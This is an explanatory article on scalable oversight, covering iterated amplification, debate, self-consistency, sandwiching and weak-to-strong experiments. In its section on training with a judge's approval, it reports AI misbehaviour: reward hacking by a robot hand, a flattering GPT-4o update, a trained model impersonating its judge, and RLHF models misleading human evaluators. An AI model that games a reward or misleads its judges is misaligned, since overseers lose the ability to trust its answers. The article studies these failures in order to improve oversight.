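# Iterated Amplification, Debate and Self-Consistency as Ways to Improve and Oversee AI Answers

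## The problem of judging answers that are hard to check

Iterated amplification, debate and self-consistency are methods for getting better answers from an AI model than its overseer could produce, or even check, alone. Iterated amplification breaks a hard question into easier ones, combines their answers, and trains the model to give the combined answer directly. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge. Self-consistency involves asking one model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. All three relate to *scalable oversight*, the problem of keeping supervision of AI accurate as its work becomes too hard for the supervisor to check directly.

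In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on how little checking people can practically do. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but set aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but nobody will answer that question all day, so the robot has to behave well with very little checking. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on the supervisors' ability, defining scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the computer scientist Julian Michael asks: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"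 So far this is mostly a research question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

In an invented example, a model has processed the 400-page file on a drug trial and answers that the file supports the claim that the drug lowers mortality. A *judge*, either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, has one hour to decide whether that answer is right. Reading the whole file would mean nearly seven pages a minute, so the judge will read only the summary and a few pages that look important. The summary may be accurate, or it may be misleading because the trial counted deaths only among patients who finished the treatment, a fact stated in only one line of an appendix.

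### Training on a judge's approval

Training by approval is already routine. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces a response, a person or a program gives it a rating, called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. When the reward comes from people's judgements, or from a model that imitates them, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

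Learning from human feedback works very well when people can recognise a good result on sight. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, with a person picking the better of two video clips each time. This took less than an hour of the person's time, and nobody had to write down what a backflip is. The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

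The robot hand is a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score used in training without doing the task better. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so switches off its vision. A commercial example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and that this probably amplified the shift. Trials with a small number of users before the launch had looked good, as one would expect if the update had made the model better at winning approval without making its answers better.

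Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this process on mathematics problems. RLAIF is the same kind of training, but with an AI model giving the feedback. They trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy. With nobody arguing against the solutions, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

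It is less clear how far this happens with human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. The rate rose from 47% to 70% in one version of the story task and from 30% to 48% for programs. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code. Their post on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the model was given too little of the story to work out the answer in more than 85% of cases, and that the automatic judge supplying the reward was given none of it. They re-ran that version of the story task without human participants, using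 a newer model and giving both the model and the judge the full story, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

So the original numbers are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, though the critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The re-run is still useful because it isolates the case where a judge cannot see the evidence. The judge's approval then does not depend on the truth, so any amount of training on it will move the model towards whatever else the judge likes instead of towards the truth.

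### Filtering by a judge's approval

One can also leave the model alone, let it write many candidate answers, and submit one that the judge accepts. This runs into a limit that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out exactly. Suppose a share $p$ of the candidates is right, and the judge accepts a right answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. If the system picks at random among accepted answers, its chance of submitting a right one climbs, as the candidates multiply, towards

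$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

and never passes it. Say the model is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates the judge will accept, on average, 18 of the 20 right ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. That makes 18 right answers in 42, or 43%, and drawing ten thousand candidates leaves the ratio where it was. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, $\tau$ and $f$ cancel and the ceiling is $p$. The system might as well have submitted the model's first answer. The judge of the trial file is in this position with respect to the line in the appendix: having read only the summary, that judge says yes whether the line is there or not.

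Adding more judges helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight model judges. Accepting a wrong answer can also be worse than having no answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which used human-written tests to filter programs, found that when the penalty for accepting a faulty program was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

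### When checking is easier than answering

The methods rely on the fact that judging an answer often takes much less skill than producing one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on extending RLHF, treats "evaluation is easier than generation" as a principle that holds across many domains. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between phones they could never build. Computer science formalizes a related idea in the class NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that a computer cannot solve all of these problems quickly.

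Leike grants exceptions to the rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is far easier than breaking the code. Another exception comes from the theory of computation. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Checking also gets harder when the work may come from someone who wants it to pass, and reward hacking creates the same difficulty even when nobody intends to fool the checker.

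It is also easier to confirm a flaw than to confirm that there are none. Leike's example is a model that writes a whole code base. A person will miss many of its bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which the program fails, the person can confirm the bug quickly. In the trial file, a check that was impossible in an hour takes a few minutes once somebody gives the page number of the line about excluded patients, but no page number could show that the file has no such line. Even a confirmed flaw may not settle the question. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the final answer only, so a judge that found a mistake in the working might still have to solve the problem to learn whether the answer was right.

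How much the asymmetry helps depends on how hard the tasks are. Leike describes the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate as staying constant, while the difficulty of tasks AI can attempt keeps rising past it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a million lines of extremely complicated code, where a person could not reliably say whether the program was safe to run.

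### Amplification and distillation

*Amplification* is any procedure that uses extra work, such as many model calls, to get a better answer than one call gives. BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, illustrates it with a book summary. The model summarises each page, then each chapter from its page summaries, then the book from the chapter summaries. Someone who would never read the whole book to check the final summary can still check the summary of a single page against that page. Letting a model run for longer, or having it reason step by step before it answers, is also amplification.

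*Distillation* means training a model to directly give the answers that a slower, amplified procedure produced. The finished summary becomes a training example, with the whole book as input and the summary as the desired output, and the model gets better at summarizing a book in one step. The improved model can then summarize the pages and chapters in the next, stronger amplified system. The model also learns any mistakes that the slow procedure makes consistently.

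An amplified answer can be given to the person who asked or used to train a model, and the two uses place different demands on the judge. When the answer goes to a person, the judge gives one verdict, and a bad verdict does its damage once. A training run collects thousands of verdicts and keeps changing the model to win more of them. Iyengar's formula treats the rate $f$ at which wrong answers slip through as a fixed property of the judge on a given task. But in the training run of Kenton and colleagues, an unchanged judge grew steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because training favoured whatever fooled it. A judge that is good enough to pick among ten answers may therefore be far too unreliable to train on.

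A method can also work better for training a model than for helping a person judge a single answer. Random errors may partly cancel out over many training examples, but they can't for a person who has only one answer. Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels regularly did better than the weaker model. So success in one use is only weak evidence of success in the other.

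### Three meanings of "beyond human-level judgement"

In the modest sense, a method works if judges do better with it than without it. To test this, an experimenter can give some judges a trial file and an hour, give others the same file and time plus the method, and compare how many verdicts each group gets right. The test requires little beyond files whose right verdict the experimenter already knows.

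Saying that help improves a judge is a much weaker claim than saying that the assisted judge matches experts whom that judge could never match alone, such as a team of biostatisticians with a month to study the file. A hurried reader who improves with help may still fall well short of those experts. Testing the stronger claim requires having the experts and trusting them enough to treat their verdict as the truth.

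The strongest claim for a method is that it gives right answers to questions no person can check, not even an expert with unlimited patience. No experiment can score a method on such questions at the time, because nobody knows the right answers. Support for the claim has to come from extrapolating results on questions people can check, along with arguments for why the pattern should continue.

### Hiding known answers from the judge

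Researchers therefore simulate the problem with tasks whose true answers they know, withholding those answers from the judge and using them only for scoring. It helps if the judge is at a real disadvantage. Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave participants five minutes. They also used MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge that the participants lacked.

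Their design follows a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, without help from experts or access to anything experts have written. Experts only grade the result at the end. Cotra's example was a group of people with no medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using an answer key in place of the experts. The non-expert group still posed a problem because, in each task, one of the five participants did far better than the others without any help (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. The researchers left those two people out.

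Leike points out that sandwiching works only where trustworthy experts exist, and recommends an alternative. The experimenter takes a real answer, plants a subtle flaw in it, and shows evaluators either the original or the flawed version at random. Some evaluators have AI assistance and others don't. The experimenter then knows of one flaw for certain, even if nobody knows what else may be wrong with the answer. A member of Leike's audience pointed out a weakness in this method, which is that an assistant might detect the tampering without understanding why the result was false.

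Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model, which makes experiments cheap and repeatable. They train the small model on true answers and record its score. A large model then learns from the small model's labels, mistakes included. Finally they train the large model on true answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

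$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A value of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes cost nothing.

Other researchers have used this measure with different baselines. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The critic therefore added 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7, a PGR of about 45%. This percentage can make the gain seem larger than it is, and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The original definition uses the judge model's own accuracy on the problems, which was 66.7%. With that baseline, the PGR is about 76%, and training without a critic already recovers more than half the gap.

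These imitations may also make the methods look better than they are. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and their trained model share similar architectures and training data, which will not be true of a person overseeing a machine. Burns and colleagues worry that superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out than the ones they tested. GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of human-level work before they trained it on a weak model's labels, so the labels only had to bring out abilities it already had. Superhuman abilities will not have appeared in human writing in the same way.

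## Amplification by splitting a question into parts

The page-by-page book summary is an example of *decomposition*, splitting a question into subquestions whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that tested the idea on people, explains it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of, which isn't enough time to learn the field. Suppose they can give up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes but runs so fast that its answer comes back immediately. One copy can look up a term while another works through an example, and the person can spend the 15 minutes deciding what to ask and combining the answers.

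### One round of amplification, and a second

With a model in place of the copied person, an overseer receives a question, writes subquestions, passes each one to a separate copy of the model, and combines the answers. A copy sees only its own subquestion and any text the overseer attaches to it. For a second round, each copy acts as the overseer of its own subquestion and consults further copies. The procedure fits in a few lines:

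```
answer(question, depth):
    if depth == 0:
        return model(question)
    subquestions = split(question)
    subanswers = [answer(q, depth - 1) for q in subquestions]
    return combine(question, subquestions, subanswers)
```

At depth 0 the model answers directly, and at depth 1 the procedure is a single round. The overseer who splits the question and combines the answers at the top level can be a person or a model.

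Ought's *One-step amplification*, part of a programming tutorial, runs one round of amplification on the question of how creatine, a food supplement, affects cognition. The model's direct answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. The model then generated subquestions, such as what creatine is and what side effects it has on cognition, and answered them separately. With those answers as background, its second answer was that the evidence was mixed, because some studies found better memory and reaction time and others found no significant effect. The second answer is more cautious, but every subanswer came from what the same model had learned in training, so the extra calls could bring out more of that information but not add to it.

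Splitting can do more when the copies read different pieces of text. In the drug-trial example, the judge acts as overseer and writes three subquestions:

1. What death rates does the file report for the drug and for the placebo?
2. Which patients do those rates leave out, and what happened to them?
3. Is the difference larger than chance would explain?

The first copy finds the results table and reports that 20 of 400 patients (5%) on the drug died, compared with 48 of 480 (10%) on the placebo. The third copy finds the same counts and calculates that chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

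The second subquestion is harder because the information could be anywhere in the file, so the copy answering it splits it again. It divides the file into 40 blocks of ten pages and gives each block to another copy, with instructions to find and quote anything about patients missing from the death rates. Thirty-seven of these copies find nothing. One returns the line in the appendix about counting deaths only among patients who finished the treatment. Another returns a table showing that 100 of the 500 patients who started on the drug stopped taking it, compared with 20 of 500 on the placebo. The last returns a follow-up note recording that 35 of those 100 patients and 4 of those 20 died. After checking the three quoted pages, which takes a few minutes, the judge can add up 55 deaths among 500 patients on the drug and 52 among 500 on the placebo, so the apparent benefit has disappeared.

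The procedure can have any number of levels. Paul Christiano imagined a person who can consult a copy of that person, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. He called the resulting tree HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It is the ideal behind his proposal of *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA). *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains the two steps that IDA alternates. In amplification, a person works with a model, and in distillation, a new model learns to imitate the two together. The person then works with the new model. If the imitation were perfect, each repetition would add a level to the tree, but it can't be perfect for every task. For example, HCH could play flawless chess by having each copy examine one possible move and pass the new position on until the copies had searched the whole game. No trained model could fit that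 search into one quick answer.

### The cost of depth and the growth of error

If every copy asks $b$ subquestions and the tree has $d$ levels below the top, the bottom level contains $b^d$ copies. With 100 assistants per copy, as in Ought's thought experiment, the bottom level has 10,000 copies when $d = 2$ and a million when $d = 3$. At 15 minutes per task, one person would need more than 28 years without a break to do the work of those million copies. Model calls cost little and can run in parallel, so small trees are practical. IDA would avoid the need for tall trees by training the model on the results of each round.

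Errors also accumulate. Suppose an answer depends on $n$ steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is $p^n$. For 100 steps at 99% each, this is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the whole chain succeeds only about 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

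The formula applies only to steps that the answer depends on. In the drug trial, a copy can skim one of the 37 irrelevant blocks without harm, but missing the line in the appendix may make the verdict wrong. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but copies of one model tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. This limits how much an overseer gains by asking a second copy to check the first, or by voting at each step.

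In a large tree, a wrong answer that sounds urgent or convincing is also more likely to reach the top than a dull one, because every overseer decides which answers to pass upwards. With millions of copies, some will produce such an answer by accident even if all are honest. One reply is that this happens in companies and bureaucracies because their members compete for credit, whereas copies of one person would share the same goals. That would remove the motive to mislead, but an overseer could still find an honest mistake convincing.

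### Ought's tests with people

IDA with a human overseer relies on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, which holds that every question can be split into easier subquestions whose answers settle it, and that repeated splitting ends in questions a capable person can answer quickly, say in 15 minutes. According to the guide, a single gap would be enough to stop progress. If the current model can answer very hard questions, but the overseer can't split even harder ones into very hard ones, amplification adds nothing at that level. Some work divides well, as assembly lines show, but people disagree about whether all the questions that matter do.

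To look for evidence, Ought had people work under these restrictions. In autumn 2018 it ran Relay, in which each player worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then passed the code to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. Ought (2018) let Relay players divide the work however they liked, whereas its other web application, Mosaic, enforced a recursive structure of questions and answers. The Relay teams solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled making the most progress when there was a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On a few other puzzles, the same player needed all ten minutes just to read the problem and the record of what others had tried.

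A later experiment tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, even when it was false, using subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations against it. Participants who hadn't read the review each saw a single step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, while others judged whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. At least four people rated each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

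Accuracy was 55% when participants saw the claim alone, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% with the full two-level argument. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose a separate passing mark for each depth after seeing the ratings. Under two other settings, the two-level version was 59% and 55% accurate, and the data can't show whether two levels work better than one. The version with 69% accuracy was cautious, accepting only one of the 25 false claims but also just 10 of the 24 true ones.

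The individual mistakes reveal more than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, although other passages made clear that they were older and that one was a college graduate. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text, Ought describes such cases as

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

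The claim looks likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely from the full text. Finding a 200-character quotation to correct that impression was hard because the relevant details were scattered through the review.

Another false claim said that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad its political statement had reached audiences around the world. The four subclaims seemed to establish this, but they left out a step the claim needed, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. The researchers examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting and found that overlooked gaps of this kind had contributed to eight of them.

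OpenAI had more success with a task that divides more naturally. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), its researchers, including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels by building up from short sections, as in the page-by-page example. About 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, but many read more like lists of events. The researchers acknowledged that splitting the book might itself be a limitation. An early detail in a mystery may matter only because of something revealed much later, so whoever summarises the early section has no reason to keep it.

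### Did the tests fail because the subtasks were too small?

*Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question posted on an AI alignment forum, notes that many people became pessimistic about factored cognition after Ought's attempts at it. It argues that IDA may still be viable, because Ought focused on subtasks that people could complete quickly, which IDA doesn't require.

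The distinction explains much of the evidence. Reading other people's notes can use up a ten-minute shift, but it would take only a small part of a week. Ought also chose to use 200-character quotations, and current models can read hundreds of pages in one call. But the size of the subtasks can't fully explain the mistake about the banned film, because participants saw the main claim and all its subclaims together and still missed the gap between them. An overseer in IDA has to notice such gaps, since combining answers includes recognising when they don't support the conclusion.

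Longer subtasks are also harder to oversee. An overseer can check a quotation at a glance, but not a week's work. The results are strong evidence against ten-minute subtasks but only weak evidence against IDA as a whole, because a group of volunteers can't build anything close to the enormous tree that HCH assumes.

### Recursive calls in recent models

Language models make larger trees practical. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had models write programs to split very long inputs. The input is stored outside the model as a variable in a programming environment, and the model initially receives only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few characters. The model writes code that cuts out pieces of the text, sends them to further model calls and stores the answers. It then receives a short extract of the output and writes more code, until it marks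 an answer as final. The code can make these calls inside loops, so a few lines can start thousands of them.

Two of the tests use a long list of general-knowledge questions, each labelled with the user who asked it. In OOLONG, the model sorts the questions by type and compares the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it lists every pair of users whose questions meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. The table gives the scores out of 100. The OOLONG-Pairs score falls for both missing and wrong pairs.

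| Setup | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no further model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Splitting work among model calls accounts for 32 points of GPT-5's improvement from 0.1 to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs. The rest, more than half, came from letting the model use code on the list. Deeper trees helped GPT-5 on both tests, but Qwen3-Coder, an open model, did worse on OOLONG with two or three levels than with one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors in its code. With more levels, the calls further down also write code, and their errors spoil the answers they return.

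In June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues found that recursion greatly lowered scores on a different kind of task. In *DAR* (2026), they gave models written rules and the facts of a case, and asked for results such as an airline baggage fee or a tax bill. GPT-5.1 scored 0.863 on the airline questions when it had all the rules in its prompt, and 0.889 when it could search them in a file. In a recursive setup based on the system of Zhang and colleagues, it scored 0.125. On tax calculations, it scored 0.543 with the rules in its prompt, 0.692 with file search and 0.114 with recursion. Yes-or-no questions about tax law were a partial exception. Compared with direct answers, recursion lowered GPT-5.1's score only from 0.700 to 0.683, and raised Qwen3-Coder's from 0.591 to 0.697.

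GPT-5.1 did well when it searched the file itself, so moving the rules out of the prompt can't alone explain its losses. Dou and colleagues don't identify the cause. They ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning setting at "none" and allowed at most ten iterations and 50 further calls, so it might do better with more reasoning or higher limits. Numerical answers may also be easier to get wrong than yes-or-no answers, because one missed exception can change a total without changing a yes to a no, but the study didn't test this explanation.

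### Why the first split matters

A bad split at the top of the tree can affect the whole result, while a wrong answer lower down affects only one branch. The copies answer the subquestions they receive and usually can't tell what the overseer forgot to ask. Suppose the judge of the drug trial had left out the second subquestion. The other two copies would still correctly report death rates of 5% and 10% and a gap that chance would rarely produce, and the judge would accept a false claim. Better copies or more levels wouldn't help, because no copy would be checking for the missing patients.

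An overseer who can ask more questions after seeing the first answers has a chance to recover from a poor first split. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did so on OOLONG, but that the first attempt was still important for the final score. Adding example runs to the prompt improved both the first split and the score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

They also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts. On the mathematics problems, it solved 26.0% directly, 5.6% with recursive calls, and 32.0% with recursive calls and hints about how to split the problems. The hints were instructions to list the subproblems, work out which ones depended on others, solve them in that order, and verify each answer before using it. Because the hints included verification, better splits may account for only part of the gain in mathematics. On the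 chess problems, recursive calls without hints raised the share solved from 36.6% to 93.0%.

The guide raises the possibility that a good split exists but the overseer isn't clever enough to find it. The overseer can make "How should I split this question?" the first subquestion and have the model answer it. But the overseer then has to judge whether the proposed parts are enough to settle the question, and Ought's participants misjudged this with the banned film.

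### Can insight be divided?

One objection to factored cognition is that some thinking can't be split into parts. A mathematician may study a problem for years before seeing that two seemingly unrelated ideas are connected, and it is hard to name a set of questions, each answerable in 15 minutes, that would have produced the same insight.

The best reply is that the mathematician's years also consist of short stretches of thought, each spent on a smaller problem and building on the earlier ones. A tree of copies lacks the mathematician's memory, including hunches that nobody has written down. But if the mathematician could write down enough of that memory, someone else could continue the work.

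Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, support part of this reply with a proof. They study a model that can start a subtask in a fresh context and receive only its answer. For inputs of length $n$ and any limit $S(n)$ of at least $n$, they prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S(n))}) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S(n)), \infty, \infty)$$

The left side is the set of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S(n)$. The right side is the set the recursive model can solve when each context is limited to roughly $S(n)$ tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, with no limit on depth or total work. So even an extremely long computation can be divided into pieces that each fit in a small context. The whole computation can be written as a huge table that records what every memory cell contains at every step. Each cell's content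 depends on only a few entries from the step before, so a copy of the model can work it out by asking other copies about those entries. Each question needs little more than a step number and a cell number.

If an insight is the result of a computation, it can therefore be divided in principle. But the tree may be exponentially deep, and questions about single memory cells would mean nothing to a human judge. The proof also begins with a program that already solves the problem. Yang and colleagues similarly relied on a known method when they trained a small model to solve logic puzzles recursively. The model learned from worked examples of a known search procedure, so it didn't have to discover how to split the puzzles. It reached 98% on easy puzzles and 64% on hard ones, although its training included no hard ones. Much larger models without this training stayed close to the 50% expected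 from guessing on the hard puzzles.

A single call can propose an idea by any method, and the tree can divide the work of checking it, so an overseer may not need to divide the insight itself. This works well for a mathematical proof, where people can examine each step separately. It works badly for some other judgements, as Ought found with a film review whose approval was clear from a whole paragraph but not from any single sentence that an expert could quote.

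## Self-consistency by sampling and majority vote

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question from a model and returns the most common one. Unlike decomposition, which uses extra model calls on different subquestions, it doesn't require a good way to split the question. It also doesn't need a judge to read the answers. It relies on a right answer often being reachable in several ways, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

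### Sampling, extracting and counting

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters the pick. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so asking again would produce much the same answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, which let the model reason differently each time. Their procedure has three steps:

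1. Show the model a few worked examples that reason step by step and end with "The answer is", followed by the new question.
2. Sample 40 responses.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and return the most frequent answer.

If $a_i$ is the final answer in response $i$, and there are $m$ responses, the method returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

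which is the answer $a$ with the largest count.

One test problem was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. At temperature zero, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its sampled responses reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other calculated that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

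On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The gain was much smaller on some other tests, such as common-sense questions, where PaLM went from 79.0% to 80.7%. A weak 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the improvement. Current models solve these problems easily, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure has barely changed.

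### Counting answers in free text

Counting votes is simple when the answer is a number or a letter. Two paragraphs of prose almost never match word for word, so voting on free-text answers requires another way to decide whether two answers are the same.

*EvidenceRL* (2026) has a model write ten responses for each patient, each listing five diagnoses. A second model turns every diagnosis into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program merges diagnoses whose embeddings are close enough. Each diagnosis gets one vote from every response that lists it, and average rank breaks ties. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) groups whole answers by their embeddings and treats the largest cluster as the majority. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) puts all the model's responses in one prompt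 and instructs the model to select the most consistent one, without using embeddings.

According to *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), exact counting works well on short answers but fails on long ones, while universal self-consistency and a similar method often lower accuracy on short answers. Merging answers by meaning can also hide an important difference. "The drug lowers mortality" and "the drug lowers mortality among patients who finished the treatment" are close in meaning by most measures, so a program could easily count them as votes for the same answer.

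### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting is much older than language models. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group choosing between two alternatives by majority. Each member is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result: the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For $n$ voters it is

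$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and nine votes, the majority has a 90% chance of being right. If $p$ is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem 30% of the time and no single wrong answer appears more than 5% of the time. A large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer. If 40% of the samples instead give the same wrong answer, a large vote will almost always pick that one, even though the model is still right 30% of the time. So the outcome depends on how often the wrong answers agree as well as on how many there are.

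When the theorem fails, it is usually because the voters are not independent. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same method. Samples from a language model share the wording of the question, any other text in the prompt and everything the model learned in training. If the prompt for nine samples contains the misleading summary of the drug trial, all nine may conclude that the drug lowers mortality, even if their reasoning is worded differently.

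Considering one question at a time satisfies the theorem's independence assumption, because separately drawn samples are independent once the question, prompt and model are fixed. But the competence assumption then fails on some questions, where the model is wrong more often than right. The encyclopedia describes this as a general tension. Holding more shared influences fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that voters are competent in every case.

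### When an average of 70% hides two kinds of question

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time overall. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of nine answers raises its accuracy to 90%, and more votes can bring it as close to 100% as anyone likes. Now suppose that 80% of the questions are ordinary and the rest are misleading. If the model has an 80% chance of being right on the ordinary ones and a 30% chance on the misleading ones, its average is still 70%.

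| Questions | Share of total | One sample | Nine votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Misleading | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Nine votes now give 80% accuracy instead of 90%, and more votes would not help. This is because voting makes the model nearly perfect on ordinary questions but reduces its chance of answering a misleading one correctly from 30% to almost zero.

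Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the general version. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters share on a given question, and $p(S)$ for the accuracy of a single vote under those circumstances. Leaving aside cases where $p(S)$ is exactly one half, the error of an ever larger majority tends to

$$P\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which is 20% in the example. Shared errors therefore put a floor under the error rate only if they sometimes push accuracy below one half. If the model had a 55% chance on the harder questions, its errors would still cluster there, but enough votes would eventually get those questions right too.

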